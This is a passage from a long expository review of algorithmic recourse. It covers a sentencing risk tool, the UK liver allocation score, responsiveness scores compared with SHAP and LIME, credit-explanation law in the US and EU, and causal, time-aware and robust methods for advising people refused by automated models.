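Lawless and colleagues also used ReVer on Pennsylvania's sentencing risk assessment instrument, a public scoring system whose underlying data they did not have. The instrument predicts whether an offender will commit another offence by adding up points for 37 features, including age, gender and criminal history. A total below 5 counts as low risk.

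Lawless and colleagues asked whether age and gender alone could prevent someone from ever counting as low risk. They froze those two characteristics and let everything else change, including past convictions and the current offence. Nobody can erase a conviction, but allowing such changes strengthens any finding that a person has no recourse.

ReVer found two confined groups. One is men aged 21 to 25. The other is presumably people under 21, because an instrument that gives younger people more points would also have to exclude men under 21. A 24-year-old man therefore cannot count as low risk, even with no previous convictions and the least serious offence on the list. He will leave the group at 26, but that doesn't help if a court sentences him before then. Lawless and colleagues call this discrimination by age and gender, and leave it to the people responsible for the instrument to decide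 whether criminal justice should allow it.

### The UK liver allocation score

Lawless and colleagues also write that a model for allocating livers in the United Kingdom precluded all young patients from getting a transplant, however ill they were. They cite a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the investigation's main claim, made by the Birmingham liver specialist Palak Trivedi, that for patients under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority on the list. Trivedi's claim is only about priority under one score, so it is narrower than the claim that no young patient could get a liver.

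The score dates from 2018. For each available liver, it uses 28 facts about the donor and the patients to estimate how long each patient would survive with the transplant and without it. The difference is the patient's transplant benefit score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The estimates stop at five years, so if a transplant would give a 30-year-old another four decades, the score counts only the gain within the first five years.

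A 2024 study measured the effect of age by calculating scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measure of liver disease, but their median scores differed greatly.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
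| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Three-quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less, while three-quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more. Narayanan and colleagues read the study as confirming a severe bias. However, its conclusion, quoted in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), is that some older patients too well to qualify for the list would outscore "many younger patients" with very severe disease. This does not mean they would outscore all such patients. The study also found that younger patients often had to be severely ill before a liver offer became likely, which implies that some could reach the necessary score.

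Younger patients were also waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that the gap was about 40 days before the new score. Part of the increase may reflect a general shortage, since British Liver Trust (2023), a patient charity, reported that the number of adults waiting had risen by 50% since 2019/20.

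Patients can also get a transplant by routes other than the score. Local doctors choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and children and emergency patients have separate priority. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, of which 1,699 used livers that local doctors had allocated.

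Figures in the same review show that younger adults were not totally excluded. A quarter of the adults who joined the non-emergency list in 2018/19 were 47 or younger, and 79% of everyone who joined that year had a transplant within two years. Even if everyone without a transplant by then had been in the youngest quarter, about 40 people in that quarter would still have received a liver, though not necessarily through the score.

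The evidence therefore shows that the score put younger patients at a large disadvantage compared with equally ill older ones, but not that every young patient had a fixed refusal. The idea of a fixed refusal also fits the liver score poorly, because the score has no set threshold. A patient's chance of a transplant depends on who else is waiting and on whether people higher up the list decline the liver.

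NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The later record is less clear. Before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure fell to 6% for those who joined in 2018/19 but has since been between 8% and 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic.

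The score came closer to excluding patients with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that its first version predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and the health service revised the calculation in October 2022.

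That revision kept the five-year limit, which a patient group had objected to in 2015, before the score came into use. In April 2025, PSC Support and other charities again asked the health service to give more weight to the years of life a transplant could add after the first five. NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the scheme at the time, and according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, draft recommendations would be presented to patients that September.

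## Explanations that name features a person cannot change

At the first lender, Ben is three points short of approval, and his old default lowers his score by exactly three points. An honest explanation of the refusal has to mention the default. Ben cannot undo it, though, so the explanation alone does not help him get the loan. He also needs advice limited to steps he can take, such as opening a savings account and repaying a debt. If the lender sent only this advice, it would hide what counted against him.

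### What an explanation is for

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Cheon and colleagues list three purposes for these notices: to reveal that a protected attribute influenced the decision, to reveal that the lender relied on wrong information, and to show how the person could get a different result in the future. Ben's notice would need a different sentence for each purpose.

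| What the lender could tell Ben | Purpose | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "We score income, savings, debts and past defaults." | Exposing discrimination | Check whether the score uses a protected attribute, such as age |
| "A past default cost you three points." | Correcting errors | Dispute the record if the default is not his |
| "We would approve you with a savings account and one debt fewer." | Recourse | Make both changes and apply again |

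The list of features is only a first check for discrimination, since a permitted feature can stand in for a protected one. The list also has to be complete, so a lender that scored age would have to include it, although applicants can't change their age.

If the default on Ben's file is someone else's, he only needs to correct the record. But if the lender only advised him to open an account and repay a debt, he would do both and get the loan without learning of the error, which could lead another lender to reject him.

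In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that a method that looks for the easiest change might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and leave the person believing that the result had been under their control. They distinguish explanations that justify a decision from those that guide the person's next steps. Features that are impossible to change may be the ones to highlight in a justification, though they are useless as guidance.

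The official interpretation of Regulation B, the American rule on credit decisions, suggests two ways to find the main reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. If the people who only just passed at Ben's lender all resemble Ana, he matches them on income, savings and debts and trails them by three points on defaults. The default is then the only reason. This is a fair justification, but Ben can do nothing with it unless the record is wrong. (Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether lenders actually use either method.)

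### Why attribution scores fail as advice

Cheon and colleagues invented a dataset that illustrates how attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME can mislead. Lenders commonly use these methods to choose the reasons they give. The dataset's two features are whether a person is 60 or older and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. Most people under 60 with that much in savings repaid their loans, and most people in every other group did not. The most accurate model therefore approves only the first group.

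Suppose a model refuses a 65-year-old applicant with no savings, and either her age or her lack of savings would be enough for a refusal. SHAP can explain the decision by comparing her with an approved applicant who differs only in these two features. It starts with the approved applicant's features and changes them to hers one at a time. The first change turns the approval into a refusal, and the second has no effect. SHAP averages over both orders, so it attributes half of the refusal to her age and half to her lack of savings, even though the model would refuse her however much she saved.

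Deleting her age from the letter because she cannot change it would make things worse. The letter would then mention only savings, and she could reasonably think that saving would get her the loan.

As in Ben's case, the attribution scores reflect only how a person differs from a baseline. Cheon and colleagues cite work by Bilodeau and others showing that features can receive different scores even when changing them has the same effect on the decision.

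### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by how often changing it works. For a refused person *x* and a feature *j*, the responsiveness score is:

**μⱼ(x) = permitted changes to feature j that lead to approval ÷ all permitted changes to feature j**

Each change includes any effects on other features. In the paper's example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor.

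| Feature | Value today | Possible new values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3 | 2 (approve), 1 (refuse), 0 (approve) | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1 (approve) | 1 |
| Age | 24 | None | 0 |

Finding a guarantor always works. Repaying loans works unless the person still has one loan left, which this model treats as worse than having two. Age scores 0 because no change to it is permitted.

A letter that lists only features with scores above 0 leaves out any feature that is useless to change on its own. A score is the chance of success if the person picked a change at random, but people do not pick at random, and many cannot make every change on the list. Cheon and colleagues describe scores based on loose limits as upper bounds, but tighter limits can raise a score. If the 24-year-old can afford to repay only one loan, the one change open to them works, so their true score for loans is 1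 rather than 2/3. Only a score of 0 is certain to stay the same under tighter limits.

Ben gets a score of 0 for every feature at the first lender because raising his income, opening an account or clearing his debts would each earn him at most two points, and he needs three. He also gets only zeros at the second lender, where he has no recourse. Cheon and colleagues recognise that a row of zeros can mean either that the prediction is fixed or that several features must change together, so the lender has to check combinations of changes to tell which.

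When several changes together would work, they suggest a warning that the features do not act separately. When no change would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the model's developers or a regulator. Withholding it makes sense if its only purpose is recourse. But if the default on Ben's record is an error, he most needs to be told about it at the second lender, where correcting the record is his only way to get the loan.

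### What refused applicants would learn

Cheon and colleagues tested the methods on the three lending datasets that Kothari and colleagues had used. Their letters named up to four features, the number that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recommends. A logistic regression model refused 56.1% of people in the HELOC dataset. The table covers the people whom logistic regression refused in each dataset. "Filtered" means the researchers removed unchangeable features before choosing the top four.

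| Share of refused people | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could succeed by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Had to change two or more | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Had no recourse | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| LIME letter named no responsive feature | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |
| SHAP letter named no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| Filtered LIME letter named none | 76.8% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
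| Filtered SHAP letter named none | 70.3% | 65.1% | 33.1% |

On HELOC, filtering reduced SHAP's failure rate only from 77.3% to 70.3%. Most of the dataset's 43 features can change in principle, so removing the others still left many that did not help. Filtering made much more difference on German Credit, where only nine of the 36 features can change.

For 59.0% of the people refused on HELOC, no single feature would have worked, so any method that sent everyone a letter would have failed at least that often. Among the 41.0% whom one change could help, SHAP named a feature that worked for about 55%, LIME for 18% and filtered SHAP for 72%. Filtering therefore helped more than the overall failure rates suggest, though it still failed more than a quarter of this group.

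A letter can also fail the test when it recommends a combination of changes that would work. If the first lender told Ben to change both his savings and his debts, the advice would be right, but the letter would fail because neither change works alone. Some of the 36.8% who had to change several features may have received useful letters like this.

Letters to people with no recourse are harder to defend. One SHAP letter to a person with no recourse listed the average age of their accounts and how much of their available credit they were using. Both can change, so the person would naturally think they should work on them.

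With responsiveness scores, every feature named in a letter could reverse the refusal on its own, but this follows from the definition of the scores and is not an experimental finding. However, only 41.0% of the people refused on HELOC received a letter, and these letters named 2.3 features on average.

(For logistic regression and random forests, the shares without recourse match those that Kothari and colleagues found. For XGBoost on HELOC, Cheon and colleagues report 53.1% and Kothari and colleagues 22.3%. The difference presumably comes from how each team fitted the model, which would mean that a developer's settings can matter as much as the choice of model type.)

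### When only a lower income would help

Even a responsive feature can mislead if the letter omits how far or in which direction to change it. Cheon and colleagues looked for such cases with an XGBoost model trained on Give Me Some Credit, this time using exact amounts instead of bands. The model rejected 23,459 people. For each person, the researchers sampled 500 possible changes to each feature the person could act on.

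One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to 66%, but not if they cut it to 55%. To be safe, they would have to get to about 50%.

SHAP named monthly income in 48.1% of its letters, and changing income alone could lead to approval in about a fifth of those. In 10.7% of cases, the model would approve the person only if their income fell, though someone who reads "monthly income" in a refusal letter will probably assume that they should earn more. One applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only income change that would have got them the loan was a cut of at least 581.

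Fewer than 7% of the letters produced with SHAP or LIME named even one feature that met three conditions: changing it alone could reverse the decision, any change past some threshold would also do so, and the change had to go in the direction people would expect. No letter named only features that met all three.

Barocas and colleagues cited advice to earn less as an example of advice that no explanation should give, but thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a pattern or be allowed to. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can produce this pattern from real borrowers' records. It does not show that any lender uses such a model, and lenders can rule the pattern out by requiring that a higher income never lower the score. Cheon and colleagues suggest a linear classifier as one way to ensure that increasing a feature always moves the score in the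 same direction. That direction may still be wrong, as it was for the borrower whose options under a linear model included another late payment.

### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues criticise all explanations that highlight a few features, whether as counterfactuals or as lists of reasons. One objection is that when a person acts to change one feature, the action can change others too. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job, and tells a rejected applicant to earn $5,000 more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job goes back to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, he may need less than $5,000, because his time in the job also increases.

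Cheon and colleagues can build such side effects into the permitted changes. But their notation assigns one set of side effects to each change in a feature, and here the same rise in income has opposite effects on time in the job, depending on how the applicant gets the extra income. An analyst would have to list actions such as "change jobs" instead of changes such as "raise income". Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about cause and effect are hard to check for any one person.

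Another objection is that finding the smallest change requires a common scale for comparing features, which methods usually take from the spread of values in the training data. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither scale would reflect what that person would find difficult.

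Responsiveness scores need no common scale, since each compares changes to a single feature, but they depend on the range of values the analyst allows. Cheon and colleagues mention a loose limit on income of one billion. If every amount up to that limit counted equally, almost any change would make the applicant a multimillionaire, and income would score close to 1 in any model that favours high earners. They also suggest weighting changes by how hard a person finds them, but their formula as printed adds up the difficulty of all the changes that work, so a feature with many easy options can look harder to change than one with a single hard option.

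The lender also sees only the part of a person's life that its model uses. Advice to stay in a job is poor for someone who needs the health insurance another employer offers. If a letter mentions only income and debt, the applicant may change jobs without knowing that this will count against her. Cheon and colleagues partly address this last problem with a version of the score that tests whether a change still works when other features shift by a limited amount. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating changes in income and career together, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation.

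To tailor advice more closely, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices. People tell such things to lawyers, who must act in their clients' interests, but lenders have no such duty. The lender could instead offer several options, or a tool for trying out changes, and let applicants use what they know about themselves. Either approach could let people reconstruct the model, a risk already noted for flipsets.

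Better scores do least to answer the objection about power, because whoever computes a responsiveness score chooses its target decision. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, and the changes that would earn someone an expensive loan may differ from those that would earn a cheap one. A lender could explain how to get the loan that makes it the most money, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper one was possible.

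Barocas and colleagues want the law to at least require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in applicants' best interests when explaining decisions, and studying what applicants who were refused did before they succeeded.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on explanations in the United States and the European Union requires a lender to give advice.

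| Law | Must give reasons? | Must give advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Yes, the principal reasons for the refusal | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Yes, how the person's data led to the result | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Yes, the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | No |

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific and actual reasons for refusing credit and may not leave out any principal reason. Lenders usually give no more than four. As Barocas and colleagues point out, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The regulation's sample reasons include bankruptcy, which an applicant cannot undo. Lawmakers hoped the notices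 would educate people about their credit, but what they required of lenders was to give reasons.

A lender could therefore break this rule by listing only responsive features. Ben's default is a principal reason for his refusal, so both lenders must include it in their letters, even if no change would help him. A lender could meet both needs with a two-part letter that gives the reasons and then lists changes that would work, or states that none would.

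The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the rule on notices. The amendment narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination if it fell more heavily on a protected group. Removing the test limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of a past default can no longer use the regulation to argue that penalising defaults falls more heavily on a protected group. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of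 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and lets them contest those decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and in 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that it does, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the consumer federation BEUC, recounts that an algorithm had rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and that the company refused to explain, partly citing trade secrets. The court required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result.

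The court also indicated that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation could therefore satisfy the GDPR. The test does not require that the person be able to make the change, so "You would have been approved had you never defaulted" might be sufficient.

BEUC wants explanations to be "actionable" in the sense that people can use them to complain or sue. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that what a person needs to know depends on the right they want to exercise. Someone needs to see the errors to exercise a right to correction, and the factors to exercise a right against discrimination. By the same reasoning, a duty to give advice would have to rest on a right to recourse, which none of these laws creates.

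Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It should matter most where a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help, since the GDPR's right concerns automated decisions.

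Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. It did not change Article 86 or the general start date. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other articles by name, but not Article 86.

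The delay may also matter after 2027. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, the amended Act generally covers operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. On that wording, a bank that keeps using an old scoring system unchanged might never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe them one under the GDPR. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

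## What happens after a person acts on the advice

Advice to a rejected loan applicant is based on their features and the lender's model at one point in time, but following it can take months or years. By the time they apply again, the changes they made may have affected other features, others may have changed with time, and the lender may be using a different model. Even if they get the loan, following the advice may not have made them more likely to repay it.

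### Changes that cause other changes

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation calculates the variable from its direct causes and a background term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. To predict how an action would affect one person, an analyst first works out the person's background terms from their current features. The analyst then replaces the equation for the variable the person changes with the variable's new value, and recalculates every variable that depends on it. Replacing the equation in this way is called an intervention.

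Karimi and colleagues argue that advice should take the form of an intervention. In their main example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone who meets this condition:

**salary + 5 · balance ≥ $225,000**

The applicant has 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so he is 25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would tell him to earn $100,000, which is a third more, or to have $30,000 in the bank. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, so the causal model includes the equation:

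**balance = 0.3 · salary + background term**

His background term is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If his salary rises to $85,000, his balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and his total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = $2.50 to the total, so he needs a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 he would need if his savings stayed the same. The paper gives the $10,000 raise as 14%, but it is 13.3%.

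Advice can also fail because of side effects, as it did for the earlier applicant who changed jobs for a higher income and lost his years of service. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the promised features only if the features a person acts on don't affect other features.

Another test of the causal method used the German Credit data. One 32-year-old man could get a loan by waiting a year and borrowing $800 less, but an ordinary method recommended waiting six years because it did not take into account that a smaller loan would also be shorter. Across 50 refused people, ordinary advice required changes that were 39% larger on average than the causal method's advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% larger when it was a decision tree. These comparisons assume that the equations fitted to the data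 are correct.

### Causes of a feature that cannot change

Karimi and colleagues add a rule that if a feature is immutable, all its direct and indirect causes count as immutable too. Without this rule, an analyst could still change the feature through the equations by acting on one of its causes.

Ben's default shows why a rule like this is necessary. A low income probably contributed to it, so the causal graph should have an arrow from "income" to "ever defaulted". If an analyst raises Ben's income in the model and recalculates everything downstream, the default might disappear. That could correctly describe what would have happened if Ben had earned more in the past, but a raise today would not remove the default from his record.

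However, the rule is too strict for this graph. It freezes Ben's income, and also his debts if they contributed to the default. At the first lender, Ben could then only open a savings account, which would bring him to 2 + 2 − 2 − 3 = −1 point. The analyst would conclude that Ben has no recourse, although he could get the loan by opening an account and repaying one debt.

The mistake comes from using one variable for income at all times. If the analyst dates the variables, the graph contains this chain:

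**income in 2022 → default in 2023 → "ever defaulted" in 2027**

Income in 2027 is a separate variable with no arrow back to the 2023 default. The rule now freezes only Ben's 2022 income, which he cannot change anyway.

Unlike Ben, Ana has never defaulted, so her income in 2027 can still affect her "ever defaulted" feature, because losing her job might lead to a first default. The analyst can cover both applicants with one equation, which sets "ever defaulted" to 1 next year if it is 1 this year or if the person defaults in between. This keeps Ben's value at 1 whatever he does, and the analyst does not have to hold Ana's income fixed.

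### When nobody knows the causal graph

Dates rule out later events as causes of earlier ones, but they do not show which earlier events affect later ones. People with higher salaries may have more savings because they can afford to save, or because careful people tend both to earn more and to save more. A raise would increase someone's savings only in the first case.

Even with the right graph, a wrong number can make the advice fail. If the applicant with the $75,000 salary actually saves 10% of any raise, each extra dollar of salary adds only 1.5 to his total. A $10,000 raise would leave him 10,000 short, and he would need a raise of about $16,700.

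Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, so they offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success. One needs only the causal graph and estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. An action that works for most of them may still fail for the applicant.

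Newer methods still have this problem. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) generate many possible changes for each person, hold immutable features at their current values, and discard changes that break causal constraints, which the method assumes are known.

Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but they argue that methods without one still make a causal assumption, which is that changing one feature affects no others. For salary and savings, that assumption is almost certainly worse than a rough estimate of how one affects the other. This is a good reason to include causal effects in advice, but it does not justify promising anyone that the advice will work.

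### Time

Some features change while a person is following advice, regardless of what they do. Age is the clearest example. If Clara waited as advised, both she and her account would be two years older. Wages, prices and interest rates also change, which can affect a person's finances or what counts as a high income.

Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, count waiting time as part of an action's cost. In an experiment modelled on German Credit, they found that a method that did not account for how long effects take could recommend actions that were the best according to the causal model but too slow to be practical.

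In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) ask whether advice still works by the time someone has carried it out. They keep the classifier fixed and let people's features change. If the process behind those features is stable over time, advice based on the average effect for similar people remains the best available. If there is a trend, the necessary change can depend on when the person completes it. In their simplest example, one feature drifts steadily downward, so the longer the person takes, the larger the change they have to make.

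A common precaution is to recommend a larger change that would work even if the person's starting features were somewhat different. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin of this kind, there is some trend and some delay for which the advice fails. Recalculating the advice later may not help either, because the new action also takes time. If Alice earns a degree and then learns that she also needs a higher income, the requirements may have changed again by the time her income rises.

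The researchers' own method forecasts a person's likely features on the date the person finishes acting on the advice, then looks for an action that works across the forecasts. They tested it on loan, income and reoffending data. For each dataset, they generated a history of 100 time steps for 2,000 people, added trends and seasonal swings, and estimated the causal equations from the first half of the history. The table gives the share of recommendations that would have led to approval in the loan data.

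| Time step when people act | Six versions of methods that ignore time | Method that forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78–92% | 82% |
| 60 | 39–65% | 89% |
| 70 | 42–66% | 84% |
| 100 | 7–39% | 72% |

In these data, people could change their income and savings, and the trend affected income. Only the forecasting method recommended changing income.

The method's advantage was inconsistent. The 72% figure has a standard deviation of 41 points over ten runs, so the method must have done badly in some of them. On the income data, its success rate at step 100 was 96%, against 97% for the best alternative. On the reoffending data, it was 78% against 87%, because the method had underestimated the trend. The experiment shows how much a trend can lower success rates, but not how often real advice stops working, because De Toni and colleagues had no records of the same borrowers applying repeatedly,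 which banks have but rarely share.

### When the lender replaces the model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and many models can fit the same data almost equally well (researchers call these models the Rashomon set). A change that reverses a refusal under one of them may not reverse it under another.

*ElliCE* searches for the smallest change that works under every model in an approximation of this set. For a linear model, the approximation is an ellipsoid of possible weights centred on the fitted ones. If *x* now stands for the person's features after the change, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives them is:

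**lowest score = score under the fitted model − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)**

The number ε limits how much worse another model may fit the data than the fitted model does. The matrix *H* measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. If the data determine the relevant weights precisely, the amount subtracted is small. The advice works under every model in the ellipsoid if the lowest score still reaches the threshold.

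The smallest change that satisfies the current model usually leaves no room for a drop in the person's score. When features can take any value, that change brings the person exactly to the threshold, so any drop puts them below it.

A feature that the user of *ElliCE* freezes still counts in the formula, because models may give it different weights. This uncertainty can increase how much a person has to change other features. Suppose that equally accurate versions of the first lender's model deduct between two and four points for a past default. Ben must then prepare for a deduction of four. Opening an account and repaying one debt is no longer enough, and he has to repay both debts.

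*ElliCE* includes a proof that, for linear models, the required distance grows as ε does. Experiments on small neural networks give a rough idea of the added distance. The table shows how often advice worked under every model in a set made by slightly altering a trained network's weights. T:Rex and ROAR are earlier methods also designed for robustness.

| Dataset | Method | Worked under every model | Average distance |
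|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | *ElliCE* | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO credit risk | T:Rex | 0% | 2.77 |
| German Credit | *ElliCE* | 100% | 4.00 |
| German Credit | T:Rex | 99% | 4.23 |
| Diabetes | *ElliCE* | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes | ROAR | 31% | 1.86 |

On the FICO data, reliable advice required changes 83% larger than T:Rex's advice, none of which worked under every model. On German Credit, it required no extra change. The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, all of which fit the same past data well. A lender that retrains after a recession, or raises its threshold, may end up with a model outside the ellipsoid.

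### Approval without improvement

All these methods are designed to change a prediction, but the lender cares about the outcome being predicted, which is whether the person will repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a change in the prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement". Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. An infected visitor who takes cough drops to suppress a symptom may be admitted but is still infected, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk of infection.

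Causal recourse can still recommend changes that improve a person's score without improving the real outcome, because its equations cover how features affect each other but not how they affect that outcome. At the first lender, Ben would gain two points by opening a savings account. But if people with accounts repay more often only because they tend to have steadier finances, opening an empty account will not make Ben more likely to repay.

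König and colleagues argue that advice of this kind is bad for both sides. A lender that promises to honour it commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, the applicant may do the work and then find that it no longer helps under a new model. A real improvement, by contrast, should help the applicant under any accurate model.

Their method therefore looks for the easiest action that gives the good outcome a high enough probability, for example at least 95%. It recommends acting only on causes of the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, had required advice to improve both the prediction and the outcome. The later paper drops the first requirement, which could rule out an easier way to improve the outcome just because the current model's prediction would not improve too.

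Approval still follows in most cases if the model's scores are accurate after people act. Let γ be the probability of improvement, *t* the approval threshold and η the probability of approval. The average score after acting then equals γ. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most *t*, so γ cannot exceed η + (1 − η)*t*. Rearranging gives:

**η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)**

With γ at 0.95 and *t* at 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get approved.

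König and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people whose causal equations were known. In one simulation, an employer predicts whether programmers are senior from their degree, experience and GitHub activity. Being senior leads to more GitHub activity, but increasing that activity does not make a programmer senior. In another simulation, every feature is a cause of the outcome. Both methods in the table used the known equations and had a target success rate of 95%.

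| Simulation | Method | Improved | Approved | Approved by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| All features are causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

Programmers given causal recourse were advised to polish their GitHub profiles. All of them passed, but none became qualified. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience, which scored about a hundred times higher on the study's cost function. That ratio depends on the function's values, which are 5 for a step in education and 0.0001 for one GitHub commit. The refitted models used the same kind of data as the original, so the comparison involving them is also evidence that real improvement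 protects people when an employer or lender replaces its model.

This protection requires even more causal knowledge than causal recourse does, because the analyst needs to know what makes people repay as well as how their features affect each other. König and colleagues acknowledge that complete causal models are rarely available, and that the less demanding version of their method still needs the causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes.

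Advice that changes people's predictions but not their actual outcomes can also force a lender to replace its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes a cycle in which people get the prediction they want without improving, the model becomes less accurate, the lender redesigns it, and earlier advice stops working. The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together, and finds that causal advice substantially reduces the incentive to game the model.

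### When recourse leads to more mistakes

Recourse can make a classifier less accurate even when everyone who follows the advice really does improve, as Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. They consider two extremes. In the "compliant" case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as people who already had the new features. In the "defiant" case, their chance of repaying stays the same. If the classifier was the most accurate possible beforehand, and the advice brings people just to the threshold, the error rate rises in both cases.

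Suppose only 10% of people with certain features would repay a loan. A lender that refuses them all is wrong about 10% of them. If they follow the advice and reach the approval threshold, where half of people repay, the lender approves them all and is wrong about 50%. In the defiant case, where still only 10% would repay, it is wrong about 90%.

Fokkema and colleagues calculate this for a simulated population in which half the people would repay and half would not. The best classifier misclassifies roughly 12% of them. If everyone it refuses follows the advice, the error rate rises to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case, because the lender now approves everyone, including the half who would not repay in the defiant case.

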